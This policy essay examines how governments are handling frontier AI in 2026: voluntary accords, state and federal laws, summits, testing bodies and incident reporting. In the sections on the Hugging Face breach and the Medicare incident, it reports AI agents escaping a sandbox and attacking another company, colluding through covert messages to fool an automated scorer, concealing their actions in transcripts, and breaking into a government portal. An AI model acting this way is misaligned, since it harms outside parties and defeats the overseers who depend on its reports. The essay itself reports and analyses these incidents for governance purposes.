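*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. A second internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and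 see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers involves a government agency, and each company's own board makes the final decision on whether the company has kept its promise. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty for that alone, although existing law may cover the harm it causes or any false statements it makes. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expects the companies to police each other and believes their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong.

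This argument has some merit, because a laboratory's rivals understand its technology better than most officials do. But rivals can't see inside its test environments, and they compete with it under the same pressures. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began breaking into outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An independent board committee might have noticed those warnings, but it would also have had to overrule the executives while the company was competing hard for customers and capital.

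The accord came 17 days after Amodei's call to slow down, faster than any legislature could have acted. Six companies committed in writing to outside auditors, including some that had shown little interest in them. The accord is soft law, so governance still lags behind AI, but Mascellino notes that it leaves room for governments to make the measures binding later. Amodei described it as only a start, while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

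### One national rule or several

Cruz's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has a sound basis. A company that puts a model online reaches every state at once and can't easily build a separate version for California, so the strictest state can set the terms for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Following different rules also takes money and time, and the innovation-first camp fears that this burden will help China.

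State laws on frontier models are so far fairly consistent. A developer can write one safety framework for California, New York and Illinois. It can also meet California's and New York's deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York spares most start-ups. The case against a patchwork of state laws will become stronger if states keep adding different duties, as Illinois has with audits and California may with resident inspectors.

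Many people who want strict rules also want a national law. Anthropic has asked for one with binding tests. In June, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The dispute is mainly over how demanding the federal law should be, whether states may set stricter rules, and which rules apply until the federal law is working.

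The 2025 moratorium would have stopped the states from regulating AI without setting a federal standard in return. If the Senate had kept it, it would probably have blocked all three frontier laws and left the country with almost no binding rules written for these models at the start of 2026. The practical effect of losing those laws is harder to judge. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it didn't prevent the break-in. A disclosure law mostly gives officials information, so a moratorium would have deprived the public of much of that information and of any stricter laws the states later built on it.

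Trahan and Obernolte's approach is more balanced because it pairs federal duties with three years of preemption. But in their June draft the three years start when the law is enacted, and the Commerce Department would still have to license auditors before inspections could begin. If licensing took as long as Europe's technical standards have, some state rules could lapse well before their replacements worked. At the pace METR has measured, three years would also be a long time to wait if the federal rule proved too weak. Congress could reduce the danger by starting preemption only when the federal duties become enforceable.

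Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would instead make the federal rule a minimum and let states pass stricter rules. This would prevent a gap, but companies would still have to follow whatever California passes in 2027, and Cruz wants a federal law to prevent that.

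## Why annual summits are said to be too slow

Governments also discuss AI with each other, most visibly at a series of global summits that began in 2023. Critics say these summits are too slow because leaders meet about once a year while companies release better models every few months, so by the time leaders respond to one generation of models, the next is already out. The four summits so far have produced no binding rules.

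### How a summit works

The summits have no treaty or permanent organisation behind them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), describes how they run. Co-author Henry de Zoete led the British government's approach to the first summit. The host government chooses the topics and guests, and its officials negotiate a declaration with officials from other countries. Leaders or ministers endorse the text over a day or two. The next host then takes over, with no permanent staff to check whether anyone kept their promises.

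Much of the negotiation happens before the summit begins. EU governments received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration through a working party on telecommunications. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still leaves the number of endorsing countries blank. According to Common Dreams, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters during the summit that there was a huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number". He hoped for more than 80 countries. A host that wants as many countries as possible to endorse a declaration has a reason to remove any wording that one of them dislikes.

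The choice of host is informal too. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to host the 2027 summit and left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

### From safety to opportunity

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, discussed safety testing with ten AI companies.

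South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul six and a half months later. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to develop a network of public institutes that study and test AI. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU set themselves the harder task of proposing, before the next summit, at what point a model's risks become severe (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australia's Department of Industry, 2024). Their examples included a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that evades human oversight. China did not join the ministers' statement (*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, Freshfields). Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments.

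France widened the agenda in February 2025 to cover subjects such as jobs and culture. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain thought the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The statement contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

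The summit series had grown from a closed meeting about risk into an event with 300,000 visitors by the time it reached New Delhi in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the New Delhi summit more of a trade show than a policy conference. The summit's declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access, training and shared tools. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026), *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". It lists 89 endorsers, though Brookings puts the number at 91, including Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States.

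The American signature was a surprise because Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, had said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings reads the signature as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. That seems right, but a text that all these governments could sign also required very little of them.

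| Summit | Time since the last one | Main results | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | – | Joint statement on frontier risks, scientific report | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 6.5 months | Company safety commitments, plan for a network of institutes | China (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 9 months | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, Britain |
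| New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 months | Voluntary schemes to spread AI tools and skills | – |
| Geneva, June 2027 | 16 months | – | – |

The companies' promises changed along with the declarations. In Seoul they had promised to define risks they would not accept, while in New Delhi, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI by the next summit and to improve testing in different languages.

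The innovation-first camp welcomes this change. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argues that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He considers the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" an improvement but worries that it is mostly cosmetic. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to want faster summits. His argument also has some appeal for governments without their own frontier laboratory, because they have much more influence over whether their hospitals and schools can use AI models than over how American companies train them.

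Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for it. The summit will take place more than a year after the one in New Delhi, so the series is no longer strictly annual. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the time horizon of AI agents would grow about thirteenfold between New Delhi and Geneva, compared with threefold between Bletchley and Seoul.

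### What continued between the summits

The Seoul commitments are the best test of whether a summit can change what companies do. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that says what level of risk would be intolerable and how it will keep its models below that level. According to a UK government press release, each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below that level. The companies also agreed to test their models by attacking them and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would set their own thresholds, taking advice from governments where appropriate. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit, which gave the companies about nine months.

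Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracked the commitments, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of their promise. A company could publish a framework and still fail this test. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, uses an easier test and records only who has published one. It names six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

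Still, twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, though no law in force required them to when the Seoul deadline passed. A public promise with a deadline appears to have worked fairly well on the large American developers and poorly on several others. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, said in 2024 that formal regulation would have to accompany the commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The summits gave nobody the power to act against a company that missed the deadline. They also let each company decide when its model had become too dangerous, which makes the strongest promise the hardest for outsiders to check.

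Bengio's report has kept to its schedule better than most of the companies have. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and an interim version was ready for Seoul. The full report came out before Paris and a new edition before New Delhi. It continued through a change of government in Britain, which had set it up, and through two summits whose hosts were more interested in other subjects.

The institutes that test AI have also continued to work together. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings found in March 2026 that it still convened the institutes' international network. Brookings also describes a scheme, launched at the Paris summit, in which AI developers report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 agreed in 2023. The OECD is already working on a second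 version.

These projects may have lasted because they need money and technical staff more than a declaration. Their funding is modest, however. In 2023, Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, an amount that the think tank Chatham House says major laboratories spend in less than a week.

### Would more frequent summits help?

Critics who call annual summits too slow assume that governments make rules at summits and would make them sooner if they met more often.

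The summits have no authority to make rules. Velasco and colleagues describe them as a forum for dialogue and consensus, which may help develop norms and standards. The binding rules on frontier models came from the EU and American states, whose legislatures set their own timetables.

Summit promises can still become part of those rules. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code of practice built on commitments from the earlier summits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish much the same kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul, and it took effect a little over 19 months after the promise. But California didn't adopt the other half of the promise, which was to abandon a model whose risks stay too high. The voluntary version seems to have made the easier half familiar to companies before legislators required it, and if so, a summit can shorten the path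 to a law.

Four summits are too few to show whether meeting more often leads to more specific promises. Seoul came soonest after the previous summit and produced the most specific promises, which seems to support the complaint that annual summits are too slow. But one of Seoul's co-hosts had also hosted Bletchley, and many of the same countries were invited, while Paris and New Delhi had new hosts, new subjects and far more guests. These differences may also have affected how specific the promises were.

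The severe-risk thresholds are a more revealing example. Ministers had nine months to develop them, and their officials could have met every week. By the end of those nine months, France was in charge of the agenda and Trump had replaced Biden. An extra summit in the autumn of 2024 might have produced a draft before the American election, but the new administration, which revoked Biden's order on safety tests, is unlikely to have honoured it.

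Chatham House thinks the real obstacle is a lack of political will, which better-designed summits won't fix. On this account, holding summits monthly would only produce vague declarations more often. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits on them. China can't accept inspections that would expose secret model weights and training methods. Each fears that the other would gain a decisive advantage from more powerful AI. Countries without frontier laboratories depend on these two for technology and don't want to risk their access by demanding strict rules.

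The explanation fits well with the New Delhi summit, where nearly everyone agreed because the text required almost nothing. It also fits how diplomacy works, since officials from two governments that want an agreement can negotiate at any time, and leaders need to meet only to settle the last disputes and sign.

However, meetings can change political will. Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits with pushing some countries to take AI governance seriously and with strengthening safety teams inside companies. Summits also set deadlines, which gave the companies a reason to finish their frameworks by February 2025. More summits would mean more deadlines, though each summit might attract less attention.

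Chatham House expects it may take a crisis to change governments' minds, as Chernobyl did on nuclear safety. One of its examples is a model failure that shows people have less control over AI than they thought. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a small case of this, and it helped change the views of company leaders but not Trump's. Perhaps the damage was too slight to count as a crisis. Chatham House advises preparing proposals in advance, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever is available, and the result may be badly designed.

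The Oxford memo offers a more practical remedy. When Velasco and colleagues wrote it in January 2025, the summits were supposed to take place about every six months. They recommended holding fewer, because they thought that six months gave governments too little time to carry out old promises and prepare new ones, and that poorer countries would struggle to keep up. They proposed one leaders' summit a year, with a smaller meeting in between where ministers and technical experts from the leading AI countries would review progress, discuss the latest science and prepare the next summit.

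Several of their other proposals aim to keep continuity when the host changes. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, supported by a small permanent staff. A core track for the leading AI countries and companies would always cover the most advanced systems, whatever else the host wanted to discuss. If this arrangement had existed in 2024, France could have added jobs and culture to the agenda without losing the thresholds.

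Governments have adopted only part of this plan. Hosts now know their turn further in advance, and Switzerland worked closely with India on the handover. But leaders' summits have become less frequent than the memo recommended. Before the Geneva summit, Switzerland plans a series of events that it calls consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These may produce good ideas, but they are poorly suited to ministers questioning each other about broken promises.

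The complaint that summits are too slow is much stronger for coordinating responses to incidents than for making rules. The next summit, in Geneva, comes eleven months after the Hugging Face break-in. Ministers could have discussed the break-in while it was recent if they had met in the autumn of 2026. Given Trump's views, they probably wouldn't have agreed on a binding rule, but they could have compared what their institutes knew and settled which governments a company should warn when its agents escape.

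### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The United Nations has set up a separate process that includes far more countries. An advisory body to the secretary-general recommended an international scientific panel on AI in 2024, and member states took up the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact. Secretary-General António Guterres did not announce the panel's formation until February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer. The panel produced its preliminary report, which included the warning about outdated data described earlier, in about five months.

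The summits moved much faster than the UN. An interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley came out about six months later, while the UN panel's first report came nearly two years after the Global Digital Compact. Most of those two years went into creating the panel, so later reports could come more quickly. The slower UN process also gives governments that were not invited to Bletchley more reason to regard the findings as partly theirs.

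The UN's political forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that it brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister who spoke for about 40 countries, asked for rules that work in practice and are guided by human rights. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he also wanted the process to be "genuinely multi-stakeholder". Such a process would give companies, researchers and campaigners a real part alongside governments.

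Kratsios had accused the Dialogue of an "atmosphere of fear" five months before it opened. Chatham House is more sympathetic but doubts that the UN can do much beyond encouraging cooperation. The UN generally can't overrule a government on technology, it lacks the necessary speed and technical staff, and spending cuts have made this worse. Because it works by consensus, its agreements can be limited to what the most reluctant country will accept.

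AI will affect almost every country, so the Dialogue's broad membership gives it a better claim than a smaller forum to speak for the people affected. But a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. A rule on testing those models depends more on the consent of those two governments than on that of the other 170 or so, however often the Dialogue meets.

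### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to make progress in a smaller group. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement and has presented Britain as an honest broker, Stanciuc reported in September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He wants to call the agreement the Manchester Compact. Manchester will host the G20 summit, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

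On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee what the compact should contain. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

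Some American states already have laws on incident reports and independent audits, so a compact could extend these duties to more countries. Governments can also promise to keep control of AI, which is the first aim, but researchers still have to work out how to guarantee it for the most capable models.

Burnham seems to have taken the complaint about speed seriously. He acted ahead of his presidency, and Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so other governments will have something specific to discuss. The G20 also avoids some of the weaknesses that Velasco and colleagues found in the AI summits. Its membership is fixed, heads of government are expected to attend, and its past, current and future hosts already work together.

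The G20 can't avoid the disagreement between its members. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. Judging by the New Delhi summit, the Trump administration might sign a voluntary compact. It might even accept outside checks on developers, since the accord that Trump announced in September recommends independent auditors. It would be much less likely to sign a compact that let foreign officials inspect American laboratories.

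In Britain, Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although it faces pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare British companies from rules that their foreign competitors don't face, but it also allows a dispute within the G20 to delay a law that Parliament could pass on its own.

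## How governments learn what frontier models can do

Most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, so governments need developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to be able to check the developers' work. Both are among Britain's aims for the G20. Before a government can respond to a new capability, someone has to notice and test it, and the result has to reach an official, who then has to work out what it means.

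The International AI Safety Report is meant to help officials interpret the evidence, which Bengio and colleagues describe as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. The report itself also takes a long time to produce. Planning for the February 2026 edition began a year earlier. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a fuller draft went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. This is a sensible way to produce a report that many governments will trust. But the two editions came out 13 months apart, and in that time the time horizon of AI agents grows about eightfold at METR's 131-day doubling time.

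A shorter review wouldn't make the tests more reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models more often detected that they were being tested or exploited loopholes in the tests. Some tests are also inconclusive. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A government that insisted on conclusive results would not have had them before the public started using the models.

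### What an outside test involves

METR says its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, although the main runs should in theory take about a day. Preparation takes up much of the remaining time. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up secure access and get used to an unfamiliar interface. For an open model, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, since many of the test tasks are private.

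METR then tries the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people check the flagged runs before settling the scores. METR also checks that the model had a large enough computing allowance to finish its work.

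Two weeks fits within the 30 days of voluntary pre-release access that Trump's executive order allows for cybersecurity testing, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. A time horizon also measures only one thing, and officials want to know about biology and chemistry too. METR's older tasks no longer gave reliable horizons for the strongest models.

Explaining an accident takes longer than measuring a capability. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of misbehaving agents could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone, whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

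### The American and British testing bodies

The American government tests models through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is now on its third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST). In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but some still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

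CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly $80 million, although most leading developers are American. The think tank IFP gave the American centre's operating budget as $15 million when it had its previous name, but even by that figure, Britain spends about five times as much.

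Unlike the EU's AI Office, CAISI and Britain's institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Britain has no dedicated AI law that would give its institute a right of access.

Voluntary access has nevertheless improved. The American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and these continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Officials can test these three companies' models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

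Developers may also supply versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This is useful because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to, and a determined user might get around the refusal.

The centre is also developing its methods. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of models. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By early December NIST had also listed new guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do something they would otherwise find harder.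 The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

The centre's management has been less steady than its technical work. ABC News reports that it hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. Its newer documents only partly address that question, because they cover how to test models or handle incidents but don't include results for particular models.

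In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

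The move might well get a worrying result to the president sooner. But Congress, the states and other governments also make decisions about AI, and they can't use a result that stays in the White House. Britain may be better placed than most to learn of one, since its institute has worked jointly with the American one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of the kind governments rely on. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters to get an accurate result, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test, and announced it on 16 July.

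Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

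The investigators first went to OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August, about six and a half weeks after the attack began. That is fast for an event in which agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last to fill gaps in the records they had received. Besides the messages and files, they had about 1,300 long transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of those examined, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

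OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, although the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other cuts that mattered to their conclusions. They thought the company had been very forthcoming.

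They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is 4% of what the American testing centre gets in a year. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some judgement calls in drafting. These admissions make the report more believable, but they are also a good reason to have investigators who don't need an invitation.

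California already had a reporting law, SB 53, with a 15-day deadline. But on 10 August a state official told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, the reporting requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI says it did contact law enforcement and other authorities.

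A shorter deadline therefore wouldn't have helped, and Hugging Face's announcement would have come before a 15-day report. A mandatory report could still have given officials OpenAI's account by early August, about three weeks before the METR investigation came out. The 10 August hearing would then have been much better informed.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is not neutral, but OpenAI, which opposed that bill, has itself asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's emergency services office told its critics that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That concern is fair, because agents probably break minor rules often, and officials could miss a serious case among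 thousands of trivial ones. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company should be easy enough to tell apart from the trivial cases.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

The other incident began a few weeks earlier, on 19 June, when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

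| What happened | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The Australian government was responsible for nine of these 92 days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody saw it until a routine check the following afternoon. Staff began checking whether the flaw was real after a weekend, and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

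More than half of the delay came before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, which it found by searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. Reporting deadlines don't shorten this part of the delay, because they normally start when a developer discovers an incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, the report would have been due nearly four weeks earlier than it came, but the breach would still have been eight weeks old.

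Neither law would have required a report to Australia. New York's wasn't yet in force, and California's requires developers to report to Californian officials, who couldn't have repaired the portal. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the breach probably wasn't serious enough to require a report under SB 53. Australia plans its own AI safety legislation in 2027. To catch a similar case sooner, that law will have to specify how closely developers must monitor their agents, as well as how quickly they must report what they find.

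The delays in the two cases differed so much partly because Hugging Face noticed its intruder, while Services Australia apparently knew nothing for 12 weeks, until it read OpenAI's email. A government can therefore shorten the delay by improving its own cybersecurity, which requires no agreement with AI companies.

### Models in use before release

Both incidents happened during internal deployment or testing, the stages outsiders see least. The Medicare agent was internal, and the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. Most official testing happens around public release. By then a company may have spent months using a model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor.

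California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The companies write these assessments themselves, and the state doesn't test the models. Only state staff with "a specific need to know" may read the assessments, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack.

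Incident reports are confidential too. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state can share them with the governor and legislators but can't release them under public records requests, and may remove what companies call trade secrets. The state's own reporting on incidents doesn't start until 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. But in August the chair of the legislature's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

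California learned more by using an older power, the investigative subpoena. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one to OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November under consumer protection and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

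The numbers come from one side of a lawsuit, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may have some force as a defence, but it is not very reassuring about the labs that have disclosed less. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described such escapes, though Meta did so soon afterwards. A regulator can't tell whether a company that has reported no escapes has safer models, poorer monitoring or more cautious lawyers.

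More frequent tests before release would not solve this. Officials would need regular information from inside the companies while models are being trained and used internally, either from mandatory reports or from evaluators with much the same access as employees.

### Officials as users of AI

Governments that receive more information also have more to read. If three experienced researchers needed AI agents to get through the Hugging Face transcripts, a regulator examining dozens of incidents will need them too. But governments have generally been slower than companies to adopt AI.

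*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that American private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would regulate AI were probably further behind than the average suggests. Vaintrob blames the gap on old computer systems, slow purchasing rules, a shortage of technical staff, and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments but barely reward successful ones.

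These figures date from spring 2025 or earlier, and some measure adoption indirectly. The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed had already more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The testing centre has since agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI service, which could make it easier for other agencies to choose a model.

Staff cuts give agencies a reason to use more AI while removing people who could check its work. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position might adopt AI quickly without understanding it well.

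Vaintrob expected that an agency that puts off AI for years might have to adopt it in a hurry after a crisis, with little time for testing or training, and might come to depend on the companies it is supposed to oversee. A regulator that uses OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's logs, for example, would want a way to check that the model hadn't missed anything, which for now takes people who know what to look for.

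## How quickly governments have regulated before

Law occasionally gets ahead of technology, although people who agree on little else in AI policy often agree that it always lags behind. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country, as far as anyone knows, had put one there. Such exceptions are rare, and the length of the lag varies enormously. The table measures the governance lag in every case from first demonstration to enforceable rule.

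| Case | First shown | Officials recognise it | Rule proposed | Rule adopted | Rule enforceable | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, China | Nov 2022 | Early 2023 | Apr 2023 | Jul 2023 | Aug 2023 | 8.5 months |
| Frontier models, California | Nov 2022 | Sep 2023 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 37 months |
| General-purpose models, EU | Nov 2022 | Early 2023 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2026 | 44 months |
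| Recombinant DNA, US | Oct 1972 | Oct 1974 | Dec 1975 | Jun 1976 | Jun 1976 | 44 months |
| Deepfakes, China | Late 2017 | 2017–2020 | Jan 2022 | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 5 years |
| Dangerous medicines, US | By 1932 | 1933 | Jun 1933 | Jun 1938 | Jun 1938 | At least 6 years |
| AI companions, China | 2014 | By Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | 12 years |
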